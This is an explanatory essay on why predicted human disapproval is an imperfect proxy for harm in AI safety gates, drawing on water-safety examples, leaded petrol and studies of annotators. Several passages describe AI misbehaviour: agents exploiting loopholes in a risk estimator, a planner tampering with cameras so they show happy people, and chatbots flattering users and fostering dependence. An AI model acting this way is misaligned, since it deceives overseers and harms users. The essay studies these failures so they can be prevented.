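# Predicted human disapproval as a proxy for actual harm

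## Harmful and judged harmful: two different quantities

To avoid doing harm, an AI system needs some way to tell harmful actions from harmless ones before it acts. One approach is to collect people's judgements about many actions, train a machine-learning model to predict such judgements, and have the system avoid any action that, according to the model, people would probably condemn. The model estimates whether people would call an action harmful, but the system's designer wants to know whether the action does harm. The two often agree, but people can overlook a harm, and they can also condemn something that hurts nobody.

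### Judgements, predictions and gates

Let H = 1 if an action x does harm, and H = 0 otherwise. Let J = 1 if the judges would call x harmful, and J = 0 otherwise. The judges are the people whose judgement the designer collects or tries to predict, such as paid raters, the system's users, or the public. Judges disagree, so the designer needs a rule, such as a majority vote, to combine their opinions into one value of J. A disapproval predictor is a learned model that takes a description of x and returns q(x), its estimate of P(J = 1 | x), the probability that the judges would call x harmful.

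The value of J depends on what the designer asks. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts about what they count as bad behaviour by AI, and drew on earlier work in moral psychology that separates disliking an act from judging it forbidden, judging it immoral, or blaming someone for it. One interviewee complained that Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept appearing where it wasn't wanted and felt "needy", which is hardly a report of harm. Raters asked "is this bad?" will therefore produce different data from raters asked "would this harm anyone?". J stands for the answer to the harm question only.

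A harm gate is a rule that blocks or penalises an action when the predicted probability of disapproval is too high. It comes in two forms:

- **Threshold:** permit x only if q(x) < t, then choose the permitted action with the highest task score.
- **Penalty:** choose the action that maximises score(x) − λq(x).

The task score measures how well an action does the job at hand. The threshold form rejects any action whose q(x) reaches t, however high its task score. The penalty form subtracts λ times q(x) from the task score, so if λ is 100, an increase of 0.1 in q(x) lowers the score by 10 points, and a sufficiently useful action can still be chosen. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a guardrail of the threshold form, but that guardrail applies the threshold to an estimated probability of H, whereas a harm gate uses J.

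### What harm means

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, starts from the orthodox account in legal theory that to harm a person is to invade, meaning block or thwart, one of their interests. People have an interest in something when they gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Feinberg's "welfare interests" are in things a person needs whatever their other aims, such as health and enough money. His "ulterior interests" grow out of stable, long-range goals like raising a family or writing a book. He reserves "invade" for human acts but grants that an earthquake does harm in the ordinary sense. Defining harm more loosely, as a setback to someone's interests, covers harm done by earthquakes, people and AI systems.

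On this account, a strong desire does not by itself create an interest. Feinberg's example is a football fan who badly wants the team to win but has no money on the match. A defeat disappoints the fan but does not harm them, because they have no stake in the result. Conversely, people have an interest in their health even if they do not care about it. A judge who reports dislike is therefore reporting something different from a judge who reports a setback to an interest, even if both use the word "harmful".

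To judge whether an event set someone back, philosophers usually compare how the person fares with how they would have fared without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this test exactly: an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if the person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than they are as a result of it. The "closest possible world" is the one that differs least from the actual world, apart from leaving out the event. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, notes that Feinberg later defended an influential version of this test.

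The test has a well-known difficulty with preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a military drone bombs a refugee camp whose inhabitants a rebel group was about to kill anyway. The bombing plainly harms the refugees, but it does not count as harm under the test because they fare no worse than they would have without it. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman says the problem is serious enough that some philosophers have suggested dropping the test, and he defends an amended version. The original test works well enough when there is no second threat.

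The comparison doesn't depend on what the person knows or feels. Feinberg distinguishes the fulfilment of a want, when the wanted thing comes about, from satisfaction, the pleasant experience of believing that it has. Either can occur without the other, and he ties harm to the objective blocking of a person's interests. Suppose someone spreads a libel about a man among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. They despise and mock him, and he never hears of it, but his interest in a good reputation has still suffered. Health is a clearer example, since some people may doubt that an unheard insult matters. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), exposure to lead can damage a child's brain and nervous system, yet most exposed children have no obvious immediate symptoms.

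### A town's water supply

Suppose an AI agent proposes operating plans for a town's water supply, and the residents judge whether a plan is harmful by tasting the water and looking at it.

Under one plan, the waterworks adds more chlorine to the water while staying within the permitted level. Chlorine kills microbes, and a small residue protects the water in the pipes. The World Health Organization (WHO) sets a health-based guideline value of 5 milligrams per litre. The chlorine fact sheet in WHO's *Guidelines for Drinking-water Quality* describes this value as conservative, because the critical study identified no level with adverse effects, and gives 0.2 to 1 milligram per litre as the usual concentration in disinfected water. According to WHO's *Acceptability aspects*, a chapter on taste, odour and appearance, most people can taste or smell chlorine well below 5 milligrams per litre,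 and some can at 0.3. It adds that consumers are naturally suspicious of unpleasant-tasting water, so residents could easily call the plan harmful.

The claim that the extra chlorine "does no harm" needs a small qualification. Chlorine reacts with organic matter to form by-products, and *Chloramine Catch* (Tibbetts, 2007) reports suspicions that they cause health problems, including some cancers. But the comparison test measures harm against the alternative, and the Government of Canada's *Chloramines in Drinking Water* puts the risks from disinfection by-products far below those of drinking inadequately disinfected water. If the town's water would otherwise be inadequately disinfected, the extra chlorine leaves residents better off, even counting the bad taste.

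Lead in drinking water reverses the pattern. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Basic Information about Lead in Drinking Water*, people cannot see, taste or smell lead dissolved in water, and testing is the only sure way to learn whether the water contains a harmful amount. The agency and the CDC agree that there is no known safe level of lead in a child's blood. Even low levels can lower IQ, slow growth, and cause behaviour and learning problems.

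A plan can add lead to drinking water without anyone intending it. In Washington, DC, switching the water supply from chlorine to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, changed the water's chemistry and released lead. *Out of Plumb*, an article on lead contamination caused by water treatment, reports that residents drank the water from 2001 to 2004 without knowing it was contaminated. The water company's records showed more than 4,000 homes above 15 parts per billion, the level at which US rules require a utility to act, and hundreds above 300. Tibbetts explains that many American water systems had moved to chloramine because of chlorine's suspected by-products, so the switch was meant to protect health. The imaginary town can make the same switch in a district with old lead pipes.

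With two further plans, the example fills all four combinations of H and J.

| | Residents would call it harmful (J = 1) | Residents would not call it harmful (J = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Does harm (H = 1)** | *River plan:* pump river water to homes with almost no treatment. It arrives brown and foul-smelling, and people fall ill. | *Chloramine plan:* switch disinfectant in a district with lead pipes. The water seems fine and contains lead. |
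| **Does no harm (H = 0)** | *Chlorine plan:* raise chlorine within the permitted level. The water is safe and tastes of chlorine. | *Pump plan:* replace a worn pump overnight. Nobody is worse off and nobody objects. |

A missed harm is an action that does harm but would not be judged harmful (H = 1, J = 0), such as the chloramine plan. A false alarm is an action that does no harm but would be judged harmful (H = 0, J = 1), such as the chlorine plan. The chlorine plan is a false alarm only as long as residents keep drinking tap water. WHO warns that people who find their water unpleasant may turn to less safe sources, and if the taste led residents to drink from a contaminated well, the plan would harm their health.

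A line of arithmetic connects the two probabilities. Harmful actions are either condemned or missed, and condemned actions are either harmful or false alarms. The share that is both harmful and condemned appears in both totals and drops out when one subtracts one from the other:

P(H = 1 | x) = P(J = 1 | x) + P(H = 1, J = 0 | x) − P(H = 0, J = 1 | x)

The probability of harm equals the probability of disapproval, plus that of a missed harm, minus that of a false alarm. The last two terms can cancel. If 10 plans in 100 do harm and residents would condemn 10 in 100, the totals match even if the residents would condemn ten harmless plans and miss every harmful one. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that the actions people condemn are the harmful ones.

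This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how a harm gate treats the four plans. The task score might reflect cost and reliability, and q(x) accurately predicts what residents would think.

| Plan | Task score | q(x) | Score − 10q(x) | Score − 100q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 90 | 0.95 | 80.5 | −5 |
| Chloramine | 80 | 0.05 | 79.5 | 75 |
| Chlorine | 70 | 0.60 | 64 | 10 |
| Pump | 40 | 0.02 | 39.8 | 38 |

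With a threshold of t = 0.2, the gate blocks the river plan and the chlorine plan, and the agent picks the chloramine plan for its higher score. A penalty of λ = 100 leads to the same choice. At λ = 10, the penalty is too small to stop the river plan from winning, even though almost every resident would condemn it. Raising λ past about 11 puts the chloramine plan first, until λ exceeds roughly 1,333 and the pump plan overtakes it. The chlorine plan never wins at any setting of t or λ, because the chloramine plan has a higher score and lower predicted disapproval. These results hold even though the predictor makes no errors about the residents, who would accept the chloramine plan because they do not know about the lead. If they did know, they would presumably object, which is why some proposals call for predicting informed judgement, the judgement people would reach with the relevant facts,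 time and clear thinking.

### Why use predicted disapproval at all

A designer might therefore prefer to predict H directly, which requires a definition of H and data about it. Under Feinberg's account, the designer must work out which interests each affected person has, and the comparison test then requires knowledge of a course of events that never took place. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition open, since their mathematics works with any account of harm that yields a yes-or-no event, and they leave the construction of a process that produces information about harm to future work. A designer who predicts J instead can begin without a theory of harm and let the judges apply whatever understanding they have.

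Judgements are also easier to collect than measurements of harm. A rater can read a description of a water plan and answer in minutes, before anyone has drunk the water. Measuring the plan's effect on children's health takes blood tests, time and a comparison group, and by then any harm has already occurred. Still, Bengio and colleagues call it impractical to label by hand the many examples that a safety constraint would need. A disapproval predictor reduces this work by extending a limited set of human answers to new actions, but this means relying on the model wherever no human has answered.

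The other attraction is that people's judgements catch most ordinary wrongs. People can object to theft, threats or brown tap water without a theory of interests. In Banks's interviews, participants also looked at seven staged exchanges in which an AI system did something wrong, such as belittling a user who had asked for encouragement or apparently cheating at a coin-flip game. Their objections mostly matched the kind of violation each exchange was meant to depict. This is modest evidence, since the sample was small and leaned liberal and the faults were easy to see, but it fits everyday experience.

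WHO deliberately uses disapproval as a safeguard for drinking water. It holds that authorities should not normally regulate or monitor a substance directly if its taste, smell or appearance would lead people to reject the water at concentrations well below the dangerous ones. A general requirement that the water be acceptable to most consumers can be enough. This is reasonable for ethylbenzene, an aromatic chemical, because people can smell it in water at between 2 and 130 micrograms per litre and its health-based value is 300, so complaints give warning before the danger. The method fails for dissolved manganese, which has a health-based value of 0.08 milligrams per litre but stays invisible at 506, the highest concentration tested, so clear water is no evidence of safety. A designer who relies on J is betting that most of the actions an AI system might take resemble ethylbenzene, with disapproval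 coming before the danger.

That bet can also get worse once the system acts on it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that tracked a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone uses it as a target. Suppose the town counts complaints about its water. At first the count follows real faults fairly well, because burst mains and dirty water make people telephone. Then the town ties the manager's bonus to a low count. The manager can now earn the bonus either by repairing mains or by making the complaints line hard to reach, and the count is low either way. A harm gate also makes q(x) a target, since an agent's plans go ahead only if they score low on it or remain worthwhile after the penalty. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists a related open problem for guardrails that predict harm itself, which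 is ensuring that the agent proposing actions has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. With a gate built on J, the agent does not even need a loophole, because a perfectly accurate q(x) is low for every harm that the judges would miss.

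## What a model trained on human judgements learns to predict

In the water example, q(x) exactly matched what the residents would think. A designer who wants such a predictor has to build it from people's answers, and the designer's choices in doing so determine what q(x) predicts.

### From an action to a prediction

The designer starts by describing each action, because the judges see only the description. "Switch the disinfectant to chloramine" and "switch the disinfectant to chloramine in a district with lead pipes" can describe the same plan, but a chemist would judge them differently. Some harms may not fit into a description at all. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues that a chatbot that adapts to its user can cause harms that emerge only over a long interaction, so an outsider who reads a single reply may find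 nothing wrong. Cha does not measure how often this happens.

Next the designer shows the descriptions to judges and collects labels. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 raters in the United States to judge a chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations where people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics, and policy violations such as promoting a product. A "yes" to any of them made the rater's overall label "unsafe". The researchers then dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104.

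Even careful raters may answer a different question from the one the designer intended. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted a small model to each DICES rater's labels to see what drove the labels. Some raters condemned a conversation because the user had behaved badly, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, which was harmless.

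Designers usually combine many answers into one label by majority vote. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating the harms of AI systems, has people and an AI model read short scenarios and pick up to two harms from a list. It keeps each harm that at least half of them chose, or the most popular one if no harm reaches half.

The designer then fits a model to the labels. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the labels. Two common losses are squared loss and log loss, also called cross-entropy. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) used squared loss in *When the Majority is Wrong* to predict how offensive people would find a text, while Oesterling and colleagues used log loss. Finally, the designer queries the model on actions that no judge has labelled.

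### What training aims at

Take one description x and write p for P(J = 1 | x). If the model's output is q, squared loss equals (1 − q)² when the label is 1 and q² when it is 0. The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the loss is smallest when q = p. Log loss is −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0, so the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is again at q = p. With enough labels, and a model flexible enough to give each description its own best prediction, training ends at q(x) = P(J = 1 | x).

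H does not appear in these formulas. Suppose 5 in 100 residents would condemn the chloramine plan. A model with q(x) = 0.05 has an expected squared loss of 0.0475. Another model, which had learned some water chemistry from other data, might output 0.95. That output would be right about the harm, but the model's expected loss would be 0.8575, about 18 times as large. Further training on the residents' labels would lower its output towards 0.05.

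Some of the judges' mistakes average out. If each judge independently overlooks a harm three times in ten, q(x) is 0.7, and a harm gate with a threshold of 0.2 blocks the action. The predictor pools many answers, so it can be more reliable than any one judge. This works only for mistakes that people make independently. No resident can taste lead, so they all miss it for the same reason, and a perfect predictor reproduces the mistake.

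### Three gaps between harm and the prediction

The distance between the probability of harm and q(x) has several sources, and a designer who wants to shrink it needs to know which one is at work. Let J* = 1 if the judges would call x harmful on informed judgement. Then

P(H = 1 | x) − q(x) = [P(H = 1 | x) − P(J* = 1 | x)] + [P(J* = 1 | x) − P(J = 1 | x)] + [P(J = 1 | x) − q(x)]

The middle terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The first bracket is the gap between harm and informed judgement. People can know all the facts and still apply a mistaken standard, for instance by ignoring losses to outsiders. The second bracket is the gap between informed and actual judgement, which exists here because some residents would object to the chloramine plan if they knew about the lead. The last bracket is the gap between actual judgement and prediction, which arises when the designer has too few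 labels, the model is too crude, or the new actions differ from those in training.

Invented figures for the chloramine plan can illustrate the three gaps. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.95, the probability that informed residents would condemn the plan is 0.90, the probability that actual residents would condemn it is 0.05, and the model's estimate is 0.08. The gaps are then 0.05, 0.85 and −0.03, which add up to 0.87.

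More labels improve only the prediction. If a designer estimates p from n independent answers, the typical sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.05, that is about 0.044 with 25 answers and 0.0044 with 2,500. Every new answer is drawn from the same population of residents, who still don't know about the lead, so q(x) converges on 0.05. The total distance from harm grows slightly here, from 0.87 to 0.90, because the model's small error had happened to put q(x) closer to the harm. The designer could ask chemists instead, but that would replace the judges and so change J.

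DICES gives a rough idea of how far actual judgement can fall short of informed judgement. Safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of them. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. If the expert labels come close to informed judgement, the crowd erred mostly by missing unsafe conversations. But the same experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied a stricter policy. The researchers also chose the conversations to include many unsafe ones, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary use.

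### How accurately models predict judgements

The gap between judgement and prediction is the easiest to measure, because a researcher can hold back some human answers and compare them with the model's. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) collected 625,000 ethical judgements on 32,000 real-life anecdotes and recorded how opinion divided on each. The gap was wide in 2020, when the best language models performed poorly on the anecdotes, though they did better on simplified situations.

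By 2025 models could predict at least one kind of social judgement very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 people in the United States had rated 50 randomly selected scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating, five times per scenario, and averaged its answers.

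The model's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average human ratings and missed them by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with three newer models. These models explained between 82% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 91% (GPT-5) of the variance, and each came closer to the average than at least 98% of the participants did.

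The comparison with people somewhat favors the models, because the participants gave their own ratings while the models had to guess the average. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but defend the comparison, arguing that a person who rates appropriateness is mostly reporting a shared norm.

GPT-5 explained more of the variance than GPT-4.5 but had a larger average error, 0.81 points, so it ranked the scenarios better but estimated their ratings less accurately. This matters because a harm gate with a fixed threshold depends on accurate estimates. The models also tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. For example, people rated reading in church 6.43 on average, perhaps because they thought of hymns and scripture, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as far off. Averaging several models would leave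 much of such an error in place.

These ratings concern appropriateness, and something can be inappropriate without being harmful. Belching at a job interview, for example, harms nobody except perhaps the applicant. To predict labels closer to harm, Oesterling and colleagues built models that work like checklists. They drew up 483 concepts, such as ammunition, and let each concept that appears in a text count only towards "unsafe". Fitted to the original human labels, these models agreed with 90% of held-out labels on drugs and weapons in the safety dataset BeaverTails, and with 76% in WildGuardMix, another safety dataset. The checklists don't represent what would happen if someone acted on the text, so the BeaverTails result shows that a model can predict safety judgements fairly well without working out any consequences.

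All of these scores treat the judges' answers as correct. If Strimling's list had included the chloramine plan and the participants had found it acceptable, a model would have been marked correct for agreeing with them. High accuracy shows that a model can stand in for a survey of familiar acts, at least in the country where people gave the ratings. High accuracy would be evidence about harm only if someone had shown separately that disapproval tracks harm for that kind of action, as it does for the smell of ethylbenzene.

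### Asking about facts and asking about rules

The wording of the question can change the labels even where it logically should make no difference. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of labellers never saw the rule and only said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Another group read the rule and said whether the meal, dog, outfit or comment broke it. Each rule came with 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people in each group labelled every one.

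The questions about features produced more violations under all four rules. The two methods should have agreed, because a violation simply meant having one of the features. The excess averaged below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for 37.8% of the meals. The excess persisted when the researchers told the first group the purpose of the features, for example that they bore on whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome".

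Models fitted to the answers about features also predicted too many violations when the researchers tested them against people's direct verdicts. Training on those answers reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they issue a verdict, because a wrong verdict may hurt someone, while a wrong description is only a factual error. If that holds for harm as well, asking "is this plan harmful?" will draw fewer objections than asking "could this plan put lead in the water?", and people will miss some borderline harms. Asking about features would reduce those misses but produce more false alarms. The experiment cannot show which set of labels lies closer to H. The researchers treat the direct verdict as correct because they want machines to reproduce human verdicts, and no measurement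 could show that an outfit violated an invented dress code.

Raters' answers also depend on whose harm the question mentions, and if it doesn't say, each rater can choose a victim. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people label AI-generated images, found that raters gave different answers about harm to themselves and harm to others, and that the size of the difference varied between demographic groups.

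### What a majority vote removes

Suppose the town considers a plan to cut pumping at night, which would leave the homes on a hill without water. The tenth of residents who live there would all object, and nobody else would. If the designer trains the model on single answers from randomly chosen residents, the best prediction is 0.10. If the designer trains it on the majority vote of a random panel, the best prediction is the probability that a majority of the panel would object, which depends on the panel's size.

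| Share of residents who object | Best q(x), single answers | Best q(x), majority of 5 | Best q(x), majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.009 | below 0.001 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the gate lets the pumping plan through under every method, although a tenth of the town loses its water. If 40% of residents lived on the hill, single answers or panels of five would block the plan. Panels of 101 would let it through, because the majority verdict of a larger panel is more reliable and reflects the minority's disapproval less.

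Fleisig and colleagues' system predicts which demographic group a possibly offensive text targets and then how members of that group would rate it. They argue that these members bear the harm and usually know most about it. Individual ratings are harder to predict than average ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, a model given only the text missed individual ratings by 0.88 on average and the average rating of a text by 0.49. Adding the raters' demographics and their answers to a short survey reduced these errors to 0.69 and 0.41.

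The pattern also appears in real labels. Oesterling and colleagues fitted one model to the overall majority label in DICES and others to the majority label within each demographic group. For most groups, they found distinct rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. College-educated raters, for example, objected when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, while raters with a high-school education or less did not. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, reports that majority votes typically default to a Western, White and male perspective, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that they can mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it.

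Dividing raters into broad groups can hide disagreement too. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed DICES ratings and found no clear differences by race or gender alone, but did find differences when the two were combined. Its statistical model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were substantially more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating. A designer who pooled both groups of women as "Asian" would average two opposite tendencies. Cha adds that people who share every such category can still disagree about what harms them.

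A minority label can also be a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that models trained on majority labels were overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. But the dataset had only three raters per post, and the researchers concede that a two-to-one split may mean one person misread the text. Such errors are a problem for Oesterling and colleagues' proposal to add the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's model so that an objection from any group counts. The change would catch harms that only one group notices, but it would also bring in false alarms from raters who misunderstood the task, unless the designer removed them first.

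Choosing the right judges works for the residents on the hill, who know that their taps are dry. The residents with lead pipes have no such sign of harm, so their answers would be as mistaken as everyone else's.

### Two models that fit the same labels

The model may contain information that the judges lack. One trained on chemistry texts as well as residents' answers could represent internally what chloramine does to lead pipes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study how to extract such information. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, but the planner chooses actions by what the cameras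 are predicted to show. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

At least two kinds of model would pass training to answer people's questions, so passing does not ensure that a model's answers draw on everything it represents. A truth reporter outputs 1 when the action does harm, while a judge simulator outputs 1 when the judges would say that it does. The four water plans show where their outputs differ.

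| Plan | Residents' label | Truth reporter | Judge simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloramine | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chlorine | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pump | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simulator makes no errors on the four labels and the truth reporter makes two, so training favours the simulator. A careful designer might therefore keep only the cases where the residents are certainly right, which are the river and pump plans. Both models fit those two labels perfectly, so the labels no longer favour either one. Which one training produces then depends on something else, such as which is easier to compute. Testing on more plans that the residents judge correctly can't distinguish the two models, because they agree on those plans as well.

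The simulator is the right choice for a designer who only wants to know what people would say. The ambiguity matters when someone reads q(x) as an estimate of harm, because even a perfect score on the labels is no more evidence that it estimates harm than that it predicts what people would say.

A laboratory could test the water, find the lead and label the chloramine plan 1. That label would rule out a model that simulates the residents, but not one that simulates people who have read the laboratory's report. The second model would match the truth reporter on every harm the laboratory can detect, but could still be wrong about harms the laboratory can't detect. This is one reason for proposals to represent what people claim and what is true as separate variables.

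## Harms that people fail to notice or misjudge

The residents with lead pipes miss the harm because nobody can taste lead. People miss other harms for other reasons, and a designer needs to know which reason applies. A laboratory test would reveal the lead, but it would not help with a harm that people can already see and enjoy.

### How leaded petrol escaped notice

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, and American filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) used blood surveys and records of petrol use to estimate that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had had over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as young children. They estimated that the population had lost about 824 million IQ points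 to lead, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an estimated 5.9 points on average. The IQ figures come from a model that converts blood lead into lost IQ, so they are less certain than their precision suggests.

When lead was first added to petrol, the danger to workers was obvious at once, but the danger to the public from exhaust was not. Rosner and Markowitz (1985) describe in *A "Gift of God"?* how five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died in October 1924 and 35 more developed severe neurological symptoms. Newspapers wrote about "loony gas", and New York City banned the sale of leaded petrol. A federal committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers, found no clear cases of lead poisoning, and reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. A few doctors, including Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial disease, had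 warned that exhaust would slowly poison the public, but most people went on buying leaded petrol for another half-century.

The same chemical caused the deaths in the factory and the damage from exhaust, but people condemned only the deaths. Several things kept them from noticing the exhaust damage.

Some harms go unnoticed because they are invisible. Nobody sees the lead in exhaust or the test score a child would have had without it. In other cases, the victims see the harm clearly but the people judging it don't. A rater in another city who reads "reduce pumping at night" may never think of the families on a hill who would be affected.

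The harm also came late. A two-year-old who breathes lead may show the effect years later at school, whereas a rater judges a plan on the day it is proposed. Chatbots raise a similar problem on a shorter scale because, as Cha argued, some of their harms emerge only over a long interaction. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran six-turn conversations between ten leading models and simulated users to catch conduct such as repeatedly encouraging a user's dependence. The models avoided the harmful behaviours that experts had defined in only 53.1% of evaluations. Because the users were simulated, this figure measures how chatbots behave, not how many people they hurt, and six turns is short compared with months of use.

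Leaded petrol also did a small amount of harm to each of many people. No parent could notice that a child's IQ score was 5.9 points lower than it would have been, but the loss is easy to see across a population. If scores without lead exposure were normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people would score below 70, a common marker of intellectual disability. Lowering every score by 5.9 points would more than double that share, to 5.4%.

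A rule that judges actions one at a time has particular trouble with harms made up of many tiny effects. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim could feel the difference made by a single press, yet by the end all the victims are in agony. Philosophers disagree about whether one press does harm, but the thousand presses together plainly do. Judges who consider each press separately might approve them all, and a harm gate that predicted their answers would then approve them too.

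Finally, the cause was hard to trace. Doctors who see mesothelioma, a rare cancer, suspect asbestos because few other things cause it, but a low test score could come from poor schooling, illness, poverty or chance. Researchers had to compare groups of children to connect low scores to lead. In 1979, for example, Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with the most lead in their shed baby teeth scored about four IQ points lower than those with the least. Connecting the lead to petrol took more evidence, such as the fall of about 37% in American blood-lead levels between 1976 and 1980, while refineries were using less lead.

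Better information could have changed people's judgement on each of these points. After researchers showed that the exhaust was harmful, governments began to withdraw leaded petrol, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

### Harms that people have no concept for

Sometimes the victim feels the harm every day and still can't report it. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker recounts the case of Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the 1970s. A senior professor repeatedly groped her and pressed himself against her. The stress made her ill, and after failing to get a transfer she left her job. When she applied for unemployment benefit and had to explain why she had left, she didn't know what to call the professor's behaviour and gave personal reasons. The authorities refused her claim. A group of women who met to discuss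 her case discovered that they had all had similar experiences, which they decided to call "sexual harassment".

Fricker calls this hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice. It occurs when people can't make sense of an important part of their experience, or can't make others understand it, because their group has had too little say in shaping society's shared concepts. The professor lacked the concept too, but this did him no harm and helped him carry on. Fricker therefore distinguishes Wood's situation from bad luck, such as having a disease that medicine does not yet understand.

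The missing concept directly affects the labels that a disapproval predictor learns from. A rater in 1970 who read a full description of the professor's conduct might have called it flirting or a lapse of manners, and answered "no" when asked whether it was harmful. Checklists are especially vulnerable, because a framework like *ECHO*, which asks people to pick harms from a list, can't record a harm that its designers didn't think to include.

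Some philosophers think Fricker overstates the gap. In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, Gaile Pohlhaus (2012) argues that marginalised groups often develop the concepts they need, but that more powerful people refuse to learn them. If the affected group already understands the harm, a designer choosing judges can ask its members. But before the women at Cornell compared their experiences, even a panel of women in Wood's position might have struggled to say what was wrong.

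### Advice that people like too much

People can also misjudge a harmful thing because they enjoy it. A chatbot that takes the user's side in every quarrel is pleasant to talk to, but it may make the quarrel worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement, flattery or approval.

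The researchers first found that 11 chatbots from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all of these posts, but the chatbots took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

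The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in all. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Cheng and colleagues had reported two of the experiments, with 1,604 participants, in an October 2025 preprint.

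| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got sycophantic replies with people who got disapproving ones. Repairing the conflict meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. The 10% drop in the live chats is about half a point on a seven-point scale, so a single conversation had a modest effect on people with a real stake in the outcome. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who got disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got sycophantic ones.

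The same participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies roughly 9 to 15% higher. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some described a chatbot that had only echoed their own view as "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not protect them from its influence.

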